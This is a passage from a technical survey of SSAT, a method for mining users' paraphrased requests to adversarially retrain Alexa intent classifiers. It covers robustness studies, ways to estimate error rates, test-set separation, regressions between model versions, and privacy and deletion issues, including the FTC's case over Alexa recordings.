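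Le and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely the variants resemble what customers say, and they leave testing the retrained model on general data to later work. Yet they say in their abstract that retraining makes the model more robust "especially in the tail distribution", meaning on rare requests. Falke and colleagues separated rare requests from common ones in their results for MARUPA, but none of the results Le and colleagues published does so.

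### Training on one kind of variation and testing on another

Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, ran a better test of whether such gains transfer. They trained a BERT model to classify intents and label slots on automatically altered requests, then tested it on mostly human-made alterations. Trained staff wrote the paraphrases, synonyms, abbreviations, changes of word form and added punctuation. The misspellings came from a public collection of real mistakes, and a program converted requests to capitals.

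They used SNIPS and ATIS, a set of requests about air travel. The table shows intent accuracy on ATIS, averaged over three training runs, for some of the combinations they tried.

| Added to the training data | Original wording | Paraphrases | Synonyms | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% | 72.2% |
| Back-translated paraphrases | 97.3% | 91.4% | 91.8% | 70.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 91.0% | 90.5% | 72.4% |
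| Misspellings | 97.4% | 84.1% | 81.7% | 75.4% |
| Capitals | 97.2% | 83.6% | 82.3% | 98.2% |
| All types, in tuned proportions | 97.5% | 91.4% | 91.7% | 98.3% |

Training on automatic synonyms helped with human paraphrases almost as much as training on automatic paraphrases did. The original model had learned shortcuts from ATIS, such as linking "flight" to one intent and "plane" to another, so swapping the two words could change its prediction. Training on examples that break such a shortcut helps with any rewording that would have triggered it. If SSAT's "tune" variants work in the same way, they could also help with phrasings that T5 never generated.

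Even training on capitals or misspellings improved accuracy on paraphrases by about 6 points, although neither changes the choice of words. Any change to the text that stops the model from relying on single words may therefore produce part of the gain. But training on paraphrases or synonyms barely improved accuracy on capitals.

These results are encouraging for SSAT because the test examples came from people, and nobody chose them to fool a particular model. But the tests are small. The ATIS paraphrase test has 217 requests, so the gain from synonym training is about 29 requests.

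The original model already classified 98.5% of the SNIPS paraphrases correctly, and training on paraphrases did not change that figure. Nearly all the improvement on SNIPS came from capitals, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 98.6% after training on all types of variation combined. This improvement matters for typed requests, but a speech recogniser can write every request in the same case. Training on variations helps only where the model has a weakness, and ATIS has fewer distinct phrasings to learn from than SNIPS.

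#### The effect on slots

Training on paraphrases made slot labelling worse. On SNIPS, the slot F-score fell from 97.0% to 94.3% on the original requests, and from 94.9% to 92.5% on the paraphrases themselves. The likely cause is that Sengupta and colleagues copied a slot label to a training paraphrase only when back-translation left the slot's value unchanged. A song title that came back with different wording therefore lost its label.

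SSAT's variants could also harm a slot model unless someone relabelled their slots. Le and colleagues measured only classification accuracy, so their results would not show any such harm.

Sengupta and colleagues also tried penalising the model for giving different outputs for a request and its altered version, an approach similar to the agreement training that Pinneri and Louizos used on guard models. On ATIS, adding labelled examples raised intent accuracy by an average of 8.3 points without the penalty and 5.9 points with it.

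### Imitating attacks that people wrote

Unlike the altered requests in those experiments, the human attacks that Sinha and colleagues trained T5 to imitate depended on the model's mistakes. People wrote these attacks in three rounds, each against a different model that judged whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Sinha and colleagues trained T5 on the first round only, then tested the retrained BERT classifier on all three.

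| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from round 1 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus TextFooler's edits | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus BERT-Attack's edits | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| The same, plus output of T5 trained on ordinary examples | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus output of T5 trained on the attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
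| The same, plus output of T5 trained on the attacks and steered towards the correct label | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Retraining the classifier on examples from TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which both replace words, lowered accuracy in the first two rounds and raised it slightly in the third. Examples from a T5 model trained on the attacks raised accuracy in all three rounds. Examples from the same model trained on ordinary text did not, so the improvement came from what T5 had learned about the attacks and not simply from the extra text. This supports training the generator on pairs that expose errors, as SSAT does.

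Random guessing among three possible answers gets about 33%, so the best classifier was only about 10 points above chance on round 2, and the classifier trained on human attacks alone was slightly below chance. Scores below chance are possible because people had selected these examples for fooling a model. The improvement is real, but most attacks on this task still worked.

Results were weaker on a second task, detecting hate speech. Examples from the steered generator raised AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one, from 0.78 to 0.80 on one later round and from 0.77 to 0.79 on another. Examples from plain imitation gave no benefit on either round. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

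#### Noisy labels that still helped

Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each of three generators and found that 51% of TextFooler's, 39% of plain T5's and 78% of steered T5's had the correct label. Although plain T5 had the worst labels, retraining on its examples still improved the classifier's accuracy by 7 to 11 points on the later rounds. Wrong labels don't always cancel the benefit of new examples, though steered T5 did at least as well on most tests.

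The steering happens while T5 is writing. Before T5 picks each word, a small classifier estimates from its internal activity which label the unfinished statement fits, and the program adjusts T5 to favour the intended label. SSAT uses its detector only after T5 has finished. Steering towards the original intent might give SSAT fewer requests like "play music from the playlist late night blues". It could also raise the paraphrase-constrained success rate, which fell when Le and colleagues tried using integrated gradients to steer T5 away from the original prediction.

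The retrained classifiers lost accuracy on ordinary examples, as SSAT's did. Sinha and colleagues did not collect new human attacks on them either. But the later rounds came from people rather than T5, which makes them stronger evidence of transfer.

SSAT may gain less from the same approach, because its mined pairs are noisier than examples from attackers who were looking for mistakes and knew the correct labels.

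#### Which artificial examples protect against realistic ones

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked a related question about security, which was whether cheap, unrealistic examples can protect a classifier against realistic attacks. For text, they trained classifiers on DeepWordBug's misspellings and attacked them with synonym replacements from TextFooler and a similar method. The misspellings gave only partial protection, and adding more of them did not close the gap. (TextFooler counts as realistic here, although readers in other studies found most of its texts suspicious.)

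To explain the results, they compared where each method moves a text in the classifier's internal vector space. One measure is the cosine similarity between the directions of the two moves. The other, which they call aggressiveness, is the length of the move compared with the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class:

aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, xⁿⁿ)

Here x is the original, x̂ is the altered version and xⁿⁿ is that nearest example. Artificial examples helped when they moved texts in similar directions to the realistic attacks and about as far. Before retraining, an operator could apply both measures to SSAT by comparing T5's moves with the moves between real mined paraphrases. If T5's moves are much shorter or go in different directions, its variants are unlikely to help with real rewordings.

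### Paraphrase training in models that score text

More recent evidence on paraphrases is less favourable. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that give a text a score instead of a class. These include retrievers and rerankers, which score how relevant a passage is to a search query, and reward models, which score a language model's answers, usually to guide its training.

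For paraphrase training, they had a language model reword each passage or answer, then penalised the scoring model for scoring the two versions differently. They ran new attacks on every trained model, making small edits to an irrelevant passage or a poor answer until it outranked a good one. The table shows the average number of simple edits, such as swapping letters or deleting words, that this took, with failed attacks counted as 512. Higher numbers mean a more robust model. Gradient training here is a method related to FGSM.

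| Model | No adversarial training | Paraphrase training | Gradient training | Training on simple edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 62.7 | 62.0 | 80.2 | 161 |
| Reranker | 122 | 114 | 168 | 270 |
| Reward model | 97.9 | 128 | 148 | 256 |

Training on paraphrases helped the reward model, made almost no difference to the retriever and slightly weakened the reranker. Training on two other attacks, which replaced words or word fragments, had much the same effects. Tamber and colleagues left paraphrases out of the combined training method they recommend.

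This is only indirect evidence about SSAT, since none of the attacks was a paraphrase. In the experiment, training on rewording mostly failed to protect a model against letter swaps and inserted text. The operator of a voice assistant has little reason to worry about letter swaps. Unlike SSAT, the attacks could also change a passage's meaning freely, because a passage that ranks first counts as a success even if its meaning is ruined.

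In training, Tamber and colleagues used every paraphrase, whether or not it caused an error, while SSAT keeps only those that changed the prediction. They also trained the models to give two texts the same score without specifying that score, whereas SSAT adds labelled examples. Their results still count against any claim that training on paraphrases makes a model robust in general.

Gradient training beat paraphrase training in all three rows, the reverse of what Le and colleagues found. This is probably because each method does best on tests that resemble its training examples. SSAT's adversarial set consists of rewordings, which favours SSAT, while small edits to letters and words are closer to the small changes gradient training makes.

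#### Paraphrases in training and in the test

Paraphrase training does better when the test also uses paraphrases. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) tested classifiers that detect the roles people and AI played in writing a text. Classifiers trained only on unaltered texts did much worse on test texts that a program had paraphrased. Those trained on texts paraphrased once kept their accuracy, even on texts paraphrased twice. Training on texts paraphrased twice added very little. This suggests that SSAT's operator would gain little from making T5's variants ever more extreme, though here too, programs wrote both the training and test paraphrases.

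Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training more directly. They trained their detector of harmful instructions either on small changes to sentence vectors or on a language model's paraphrases, without selecting paraphrases that fooled the detector. They tested it on separate collections of attacks, including one that adapts its wording to each defence. Both kinds of training helped, and paraphrases tended to do somewhat better. That advantage is far smaller than SSAT's 60-point lead over FGSM, probably in part because the test attacks did not come from the same generator as the training paraphrases.

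## Testing a classifier with mined examples

Le and colleagues showed that retraining corrected most of the German model's errors on SSAT's variants. That result doesn't measure how often the assistant misunderstands its users, which needs a different test. An operator can check whether a fix worked by running the new model on a saved set of requests that the old model got wrong. To estimate how common errors are, the operator has to choose pairs of paraphrases without looking at the model's predictions, then count how many pairs get two different labels.

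### Why known failures give no error rate

A test set made up only of a model's errors can't show how often the model is wrong. If an operator collects 500 labelled requests that the current model gets wrong, the model's accuracy on them is 0% by construction. Its error rate is 5% if those are all the errors in 10,000 requests, but 0.005% if they are all the errors in 10 million. SSAT's success rate isn't an error rate either, because it depends on how many variants the program tries.

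If a new model gets 400 of the 500 requests right, the fix accounts for less than that 80%, because some of those predictions would have changed without it. Si and colleagues found that a new random seed alone can make a model classify many old adversarial examples correctly.

An operator can measure this effect by retraining the old model on its old data with a new seed and running it on the same 500 requests. If the retrained model gets 200 right and the repaired model gets 400, the repair accounts for about 200 of the 400 corrections. Averaging over several seeds would make the comparison more reliable.

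### A lower bound on the error rate

SSAT's search discards pairs with matching labels before the paraphrase detector runs, so its output can't be used to calculate how often the classifier gives paraphrases different labels. To estimate that rate, an operator can sample utterances at random, retrieve their neighbours, run the detector on all the resulting pairs, and only then look at the classifier's labels. Each utterance must appear in only one pair, because otherwise a single misclassified utterance could produce several disagreements.

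Suppose there are n separate pairs, and the classifier gives different labels in d of them. It has made 2n predictions, and at least one is wrong in each disagreeing pair. Therefore

number of errors ≥ d, and error rate ≥ d / 2n

If the predictions disagree in 80 of 1,000 pairs, at least 80 of the 2,000 predictions (4%) are wrong. This minimum is exact for those predictions. As an estimate for all the pairs the operator could have sampled, it has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points.

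The calculation assumes that both members of every pair have the same correct label. If the detector is right about only 80% of the disagreeing pairs, 64 of them must contain an error, and the bound falls to 64 / 2,000, or 3.2%. The denominator stays at 2,000 because the classifier still made two predictions for each of the other 16 pairs.

The detector's precision on the disagreeing pairs matters more than its overall precision, and is usually lower. If 20 of the 1,000 pairs have different correct intents, the detector's overall precision is 98%. But a good classifier will give different labels in most of those 20 pairs. If it does so in 16, they make up a fifth of the 80 disagreements, and the detector's precision on the disagreements is only 80%. A person can check 80 pairs in an hour or two, so an operator doesn't have to rely on an estimate.

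#### Errors that the bound misses

The same reasoning applies to two models that classify the same text. Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004) showed in *Co-Validation* that the rate at which two independently trained models disagree on unlabelled data gives a lower bound on their error. Jiang and Baek (2022) explain in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* that two copies of a network trained with different random seeds can disagree at any rate from zero, if they make the same mistakes, to twice the error rate, if their mistakes never coincide.

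Jiang and Baek found that the rate of disagreement was very close to the error rate. An operator could therefore train two copies of an intent model and compare their labels on live traffic, without needing paraphrases. This would give an estimate of the error rate instead of a lower bound. However, the match was observed in trained networks and is not guaranteed, so the operator should first check it on a labelled sample of traffic.

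For two phrasings and one model, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, give a formula that shows how much a disagreement rate can miss. They define paraphrastic consistency as the probability that a model gets two phrasings of a problem both right or both wrong:

P_C = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²]

Here θ is the share of a problem's phrasings that the model gets right, and E is the average over all problems. Suppose a model is 80% accurate. If it gets every phrasing right for 80% of problems and every phrasing wrong for the rest, P_C is 1. If it gets 80% of the phrasings right for each problem, P_C is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

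With two labels, the disagreement rate is 1 − P_C. This is 0% for the first model and 32% for the second, which gives lower bounds on the error rate of 0% and 16%. The true error rate is 20% in both cases. With many intents, two wrong labels can also differ, which exposes some shared errors.

Srikanth and colleagues measured consistency on 7,782 paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems, all written and checked by people. Consistency rose sharply with more pre-training but not with more fine-tuning, and no model combined high accuracy with high consistency. Human-written paraphrases avoid the detector's mistakes, but they cost more than mined ones and may differ from what users say.

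### Counting requests instead of phrasings

The 4% in the example is a share of distinct phrasings. Users care about the share of their requests that go wrong, which depends on how often they use each phrasing. Let w(u) be the number of times that u occurs in the traffic. If the classifier disagrees on u and v, it gets at least one of them wrong, and in the best case that is the rarer one. So

share of requests misclassified ≥ Σ min(w(u), w(v)) over disagreeing pairs / Σ (w(u) + w(v)) over all pairs

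Suppose each of the 1,000 pairs has one phrasing that occurs 99 times and one that occurs once. The pairs then cover 100,000 requests, and 80 disagreements guarantee only 80 errors, an error rate of 0.08%.

The true figure could be far higher, because the classifier may have misclassified the common phrasing in some pairs. If annotators found that it had misclassified the common phrasing in 5 of the 80 pairs, and only the rare phrasing in the other 75, the total would be 5 × 99 + 75 = 570 errors, or 0.57%, and most of them would come from those five pairs. An operator who removes duplicates before the search should therefore keep a count of each utterance.

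The share of phrasings better measures how well the classifier handles variation, while the share of requests is closer to what users experience. Neither figure covers utterances with no detected paraphrase in the traffic, which probably include many of the strangest ones. An operator can label a random sample of these unmatched utterances separately.

### Keeping the test set separate

A test set is supposed to measure how a classifier handles wording it hasn't learned from. If the training data contain "add this tune to my blues playlist" and the test set contains "add this tune to my jazz playlist", a correct answer is weak evidence that the classifier can handle new wording. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't remove the test request, because it differs from the training request by one word.

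One solution is to replace slot values with placeholders before comparing utterances, as Falke and colleagues did when building training pairs for their paraphrase detector. Both requests then become "add this tune to my $Playlist playlist", and the operator can put them on the same side of the split. To handle reworded requests, the operator can also link every pair that the detector classifies as paraphrases, then assign each linked group entirely to training or to testing.

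Groups made by linking similar utterances can grow very large, since utterance u may link to v and v to w even if u and w have little in common. A few wrong links could join most of the traffic into one group. A simpler method is to choose the test utterances first and then remove their close neighbours from the training data. This loses some training examples, but only those close to a test utterance, so long chains of links don't matter.

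The operator has to repeat this check at every release. Verena Weber, a co-author of the SSAT paper who worked on Alexa's German and French models, explains in DataTalks.Club's *Launching a Freelance Generative AI Business* that each update added new training data, some of it from a random sample of live traffic. A request used as a test case in March could easily enter the training data in April.

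Removing every familiar request would make the test unrepresentative of traffic, because users often repeat common requests. To measure overall accuracy, an operator needs a random sample with its repeats left in. The separated set measures how well the classifier handles new wording, and the two scores shouldn't be averaged.

Weber also says that the team began showing annotators the model's interpretation of each training example and having them correct it only where necessary. This saved time and made the labels more consistent. The same procedure would be risky for a test set, because an annotator may accept a plausible but wrong interpretation, and the model's error would then be scored as correct. Test labels should come from people who haven't seen the model's prediction.

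### Tests that penalise one model more than its rivals

Suppose models A and B each misclassify 50 of 1,000 requests, including 20 that both get wrong. On a test set made of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 60%. On B's failures, the scores are reversed. The models are equally accurate, so the difference in scores comes entirely from which model supplied the examples.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this problem with 18 pre-trained models on four language tasks. They used a procedure called AFLite to remove easy examples from existing test sets. AFLite takes the internal vectors of one model, called the adversary, and trains many simple classifiers on them using random parts of the training data. It then discards the examples that most of these classifiers get right. They repeated this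 with each of the 18 models as the adversary and tested all the models on the remaining examples.

The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one statement follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, while random guessing would score about 33%. But the ranking of the models changed from one adversary to the next. When the tested model and the adversary came from the same pre-trained model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

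Some of the instability is unsurprising, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few examples can change a model's rank. But chance can't explain why models consistently did worse relative to the others on sets filtered with their own vectors.

Examples that people wrote to fool a model provide more limited evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. On two rounds of examples written to fool RoBERTa-large, most models scored at about chance, while RoBERTa-large itself scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues could test only two adversary models in this part of the study, and they caution against strong conclusions.

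They also found that stronger adversaries left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. These examples may be hard, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Mining also tends to select such examples, because a wrong label looks like a model error. If 2% of the labels in a large test set are wrong and a model misclassifies another 2% of requests, about half of its apparent failures will be labelling mistakes. Before using these failures to compare models, an operator should have several people relabel them and set aside those on which they can't agree.

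#### Using several models, or mining again

Phang and colleagues suggest combining several adversaries, though they didn't test the idea. In the example with A and B, pooling the failures gives 80 requests, and each model gets 30 of them right, so the comparison is even. A third model whose failures weren't used to build the pool would still have an advantage. Combining adversaries also costs more, and Phang and colleagues expect it would still select too many examples with disputed labels.

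Si and colleagues recommend generating a new set of examples against every model under test. They found that published studies were often unclear about whether they had done this, and had to email some researchers to find out. An operator following this advice would repeat the search for each release. Reusing SSAT's old generator may not be enough, because T5 learned from pairs of texts to which the old model gave different labels. The old generator could miss a new model's weaknesses and make that model look more robust than it is. For a fair comparison, the operator would mine new pairs using each model's own labels, retrain the generator and allow the same number of attempts against each model.

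The objection applies much less to a disagreement rate measured on pairs chosen without looking at any predictions, because no model's errors influenced the choice. These pairs are better than known failures for choosing between two classifiers. Known failures are still useful for checking a fix to the model that produced them.

### Errors that a new version introduces

A new model can be more accurate overall and still fail on requests that the old one handled. *Positive-Congruent Training* calls such a change a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as

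NFR = (number of examples that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong) / N

where N is the number of test examples. If an old model gets 950 of 1,000 requests right and a new one gets 960, the new model may have fixed 10 errors and introduced none. It may also have fixed 35 and introduced 25, which is a negative flip rate of 2.5%. Accuracy rises by one point in both cases, but in the second, 25 requests that used to work have stopped working.

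Negative flips are common. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) reports them across the tasks in GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports rates for tasks whose output is a structure instead of a single class. Changing only the random seed produced a negative flip rate of at least 1.55%. In some updates, about 30% of the new model's errors were on examples the old model had got right, and the negative flip rate could exceed the gain in accuracy.

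These results matter for SSAT because Le and colleagues report only the net change on ordinary requests, a drop of about one point. Considerably more requests may have stopped working than that drop suggests, because others that started working would have offset some of the losses.

An operator can also look for regressions without labelled data by finding pairs of paraphrases that the old model labelled the same and the new model labels differently. At least one of the new predictions in each pair is wrong, so these pairs give annotators a short list to check first. A pair may not be a regression, because the old model may have been wrong about both requests and the new one may have corrected one of them.

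#### Regression checks at Alexa

In the MLOps Community podcast *GenAI in Production* (2024), Weber says that when an update broke an important request, users were annoyed and the team received a high-severity ticket. The team therefore had a complicated process for checking that the most frequent utterances still worked after each retraining. To reduce that work, it followed *Positive-Congruent Training* and added a term to the training loss that discourages negative flips. In the DataTalks.Club interview, she describes giving more weight to high-traffic utterances during retraining. She notes that such training prevents some negative flips but not all.

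Xie and colleagues similarly aim to train the new model while keeping the negative flip rate at or near zero. They approximate this with distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce another model's outputs. They also found that combining several models reduced regressions. Copying the old model can also preserve its mistakes, so an operator who is also training on mined failures should exclude them from any loss term that rewards agreement with the old model.

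Researchers have since used negative flips to track regressions in language models after a version update or further training on human preferences, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). That paper itself uses them to measure how many correct answers a model loses when it gains the option of declining to answer.

#### Generated variants as test cases

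Weber also says that the SSAT team couldn't use everything T5 produced. By her account, the team explored and spot-checked the output, then used what it found to write rules for cleaning up the generated training data. The SSAT paper describes the automatic paraphrase detector but not these rules, so a team that copied the published method might end up with worse data than Alexa's. Weber doesn't say how many variants the rules removed.

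People should check every variant used for testing themselves, because rules based on spot checks can miss an unusual mistake. A wrong label may do little harm among thousands of training examples, but in a set of 200 regression tests it would block a good release or push developers to make the model reproduce the wrong label. Testing needs few enough variants for people to read them all.

### How far rewording still changes the answer

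*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, August 2026) compared intent classifiers built on large language models. The main task was to decide whether a prompt concerned mathematics, code or general text, so that a system could send it to a suitable model. This is much easier than choosing between 60 intents, and most of the classifiers scored close to 100% on prompts from the same sources as their training examples.

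Chen and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, to look like coding tasks. The easy version changed the vocabulary, the medium version changed the structure, and the hard version changed the genre, for example by presenting a problem as a bug report. According to the researchers, people can still recognise all three versions as mathematics.

The table shows the percentage that each classifier labelled as mathematics. The first five classifiers use the internal vectors of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Avg-MLP and Tail-MLP are small neural networks trained on the average vector and the last vector of a prompt, respectively. NormStat and VecStat compare statistics of the vectors with typical values for each class, without training a network. The two versions of VecStat measure the difference from these values in different ways. For the last two rows,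 Chen and colleagues asked the GPT-5 models directly for a label.

| Classifier | Original | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg-MLP | 86.9 | 11.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Tail-MLP | 96.8 | 61.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| NormStat | 97.9 | 92.3 | 80.7 | 0.0 |
| VecStat (KL divergence) | 96.6 | 70.9 | 32.3 | 0.0 |
| VecStat (cosine) | 96.8 | 64.9 | 30.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-Nano | – | 93 | 64 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | – | 98 | 98 | 64 |

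Both trained classifiers failed almost completely on the medium version, and all five that use Qwen's vectors failed on the hard one. These classifiers did worse than random guessing, which would get about 33% with three classes, so the coding vocabulary evidently misled them rather than just making them unsure. GPT-5 did far better, but asking a large model about every request costs much more than running a small classifier.

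These rewrites are a harsher test than ordinary paraphrases because they were written to mislead. They show how badly a classifier can fail, but they don't measure how often users would cause such failures. On the hard version, the correct label is debatable, since a system might reasonably send a bug report to a coding model.

A classifier can fail on unaltered text simply because it comes from a new source. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, which is similar to the BERT models that SSAT targets, on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, along with code and general text. It labelled 100% of new GSM8K problems correctly but only 42% of MATH500 problems, before any had been rewritten. A test set from the same source as the training data would not have revealed this weakness.

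Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods without training are generally more robust. Their comparison is fairer than one based on a single model's failures, because every classifier was tested on the same rewritten problems. But all of those problems have the label "mathematics", so a classifier that rarely predicts "code" has an advantage. NormStat, which did best of the five on the easy and medium versions, classified only 25% of the prompts in HumanEval, a set of coding problems, as code. Some of its apparent robustness may come from how rarely it predicts "code". Testing the classifiers on coding tasks rewritten to look like mathematics would show how much.

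## Risks of drawing on users' requests: privacy, skew and planted text

SSAT mines users' requests because users phrase them in ways that no developer would think of. But the operator of an assistant doesn't control what the requests contain or who sends them. A request may include a name or phone number that the user later wants deleted. A few heavy users may supply most of the phrasings, and someone could send requests purely to influence the model.

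### Deleting a request from the whole pipeline

Le and colleagues anonymised the German and French traffic so that nobody could identify a user from it. They also write that an operator has to keep the generator up to date, so that data customers have removed are not used in any future application of the model. These aims conflict, because the operator must know which requests are a customer's to delete them, and anonymisation removes that link.

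Complete anonymisation is also hard. "Call Dr Weiss about Anna's insulin" reveals a lot even without an account number. Replacing slot values with placeholders would remove most names, but only if the slot model recognises them. SSAT looks for requests that the assistant tends to misunderstand, so the slot model may miss names in them.

An operator that keeps the link still has to find every copy of a deleted request. The request may survive in the traffic store, the embedding index, the mined pairs, the generator, its variants, the retrained classifier and the saved test sets. Each mined pair contains two requests, often from different people, and must be removed if either request is deleted. If users independently delete 5% of requests, about 10% of pairs lose at least one member.

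Deleting a user's request from the stored data does not remove its effect on a generator already trained on it. Training on one pair slightly changes many of T5's parameters, and later pairs change the same parameters again, so the effect of one request cannot be isolated and removed. The dependable remedy is to retrain the original T5 without the deleted request. The old generator's variants also need to be replaced, and any classifier trained on them needs to be retrained without them.

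A workable compromise is to keep the link between requests and accounts in a separate, restricted store and rebuild the generator on a fixed schedule from the requests that have not been deleted. With monthly rebuilds, a deleted request would influence the generator for about a month at most.

### What a fine-tuned model remembers

Language models can reproduce text from their training data. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes a way to test for this by planting an invented secret, called a canary, in the training data and measuring its exposure:

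exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

The rank is the secret's position when the model orders all the possibilities from most to least probable. With about a billion (2³⁰) possibilities, a secret ranked first has an exposure of 30, and one ranked 1,024th has an exposure of 20. The researchers could always extract the secret when its exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (Values above 30 are possible because they estimated the rank.)

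*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) confirms that more copies of a canary make a model more likely to memorise it. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing duplicates substantially reduced the risk of extraction. SSAT's operator also has other reasons to remove duplicates.

A request that occurs only once may still be at risk. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a personal detail appeared in the training data poorly predicted whether researchers could extract it. This is compatible with the canary results, because canary tests vary the number of copies and hold other things fixed, while this study compared different details, some of which were probably easier to memorise than others. The details also appeared only in the model's inputs, not in the text it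 was learning to write. Both utterances in an SSAT pair are therefore at risk, although T5 learns to write only one of them.

A low average privacy risk can hide a high risk to some people. *TRAP* (2026) describes an audit of medical imaging models in which an attack to infer whether a patient's data had been used in training barely beat chance overall. But it was almost perfectly accurate for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups. Users who phrase their requests to an assistant unusually could be similarly exposed.

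Further training on other text does not reliably erase a request from a model. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT on new data led it to output pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

The retrained classifier can leak text too, though probably much less. In *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* (2022), researchers planted a canary (a test phrase) 100 times in the rarest class of a topic classifier's training data, then recovered up to its last three tokens (words or word fragments) from the classifier. One request would normally get far less exposure than that.

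None of these studies tested a T5 model trained on short requests to an assistant, most of which reveal little about anyone. Outsiders also don't normally have access to the generator. A more likely problem is that a deleted request reappears among the variants that annotators read and developers save. An operator can check for this by planting canaries among the mined pairs. The canaries should vary in wording and position, because *Unmasking the Secret Code* found that a low risk in one test isn't enough evidence of a low risk in another.

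### The US case over Alexa recordings

In May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Amazon over its handling of Alexa users' data. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), until mid-2019 Amazon deleted audio recordings on request but kept the written transcripts and used them to improve its products. The transcript and the "play" button both disappeared from the user's screen, so users could reasonably think that Amazon had deleted both the recording and the text.

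SSAT mines transcripts, but the complaint doesn't mention SSAT, and there is no evidence that SSAT's German and French data included requests users had deleted.

Amazon also kept children's recordings indefinitely by default, in part, it said, to improve speech recognition. Three FTC commissioners rejected that justification in a separate statement, quoted by Fortune (2023): "Machine learning is no excuse to break the law." Amazon agreed to pay $25 million without admitting or denying the allegations. A federal court has since entered the order, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*.

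The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) covers trained models as well as stored data. After processing a deletion, Amazon may not use the deleted information to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models, but it may keep using data products it created before the deletion. If a customer deleted a request after Amazon had trained a generator on it, Amazon could keep the generator but would have to leave the request out of the next one. Le and colleagues are stricter and want deleted data kept out of any future application of the model. The FTC was also stricter with Ring, Amazon's home-camera subsidiary, which it ordered to destroy algorithms, according to Fortune.

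The order exempts transcripts that contain no personal information and can't reasonably be linked to any. Properly anonymised traffic is therefore exempt, but a transcript that includes someone's full name or phone number is not. In its guidance on the case, the FTC tells other businesses to delete files from back-ups and separate databases too. For SSAT, that would include the mined pairs and the embedding index.

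#### What has changed at Amazon

According to *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, its privacy page for US customers, Amazon now deletes transcripts and typed requests along with the audio. The page also lists exceptions that matter for a method like SSAT. Amazon may keep de-identified copies after a deletion request, and it may keep using systems trained on the data. If a customer chooses not to save voice recordings, Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days, partly to improve its services, unless the customer deletes them sooner. Thirty days is long enough to mine the transcripts and train a generator on them. The main change is that Amazon now discloses what it keeps.

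Amazon has weakened some controls. Until March 2025, owners of three Echo models could have their requests processed on the device without sending recordings to Amazon. Engadget's *Amazon is getting rid of the option for Echo devices* reports that Amazon ended this option because its new generative AI features rely on cloud computing. Amazon pointed out in its response to the 2023 settlement that customers could delete recordings by voice. By October 2026, this no longer worked on devices running Amazon Kids or Alexa+, the generative version of the assistant, according to Engadget's *The reason your Amazon Alexa devices are always listening*.

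### Frequent users and rare phrasings

Le and colleagues warn that a model trained on live traffic may overfit to the groups that use it most. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 requests a month and another 9,000 each send five. The heavy users are 10% of the people but send 69% of the requests, so most of the mined pairs will probably contain their phrasings. The generator then learns those phrasings, and the retrained classifier improves most for the heavy users.

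Removing duplicates reduces the weight of common requests, but heavy users still contribute more distinct phrasings. Limiting the number of requests per account works better. In the example, sampling five requests from each person reduces the heavy users' share to 10%. The operator has to apply the limit before removing account identifiers, because afterwards it can't tell which requests came from the same account.

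Speakers of a rare dialect face a further problem, because a phrasing has to pass three steps before SSAT can learn from it. The traffic must contain a paraphrase, the encoder must place the two close together, and the paraphrase detector must accept the pair. Speech recognition can garble the request even before these steps. Moderate disadvantages at each step multiply. In an invented example, a common phrasing with a 90% chance at each of the three steps gets through 73% of the time, while a dialect phrasing with a 60% chance at each gets through 22% of the time.

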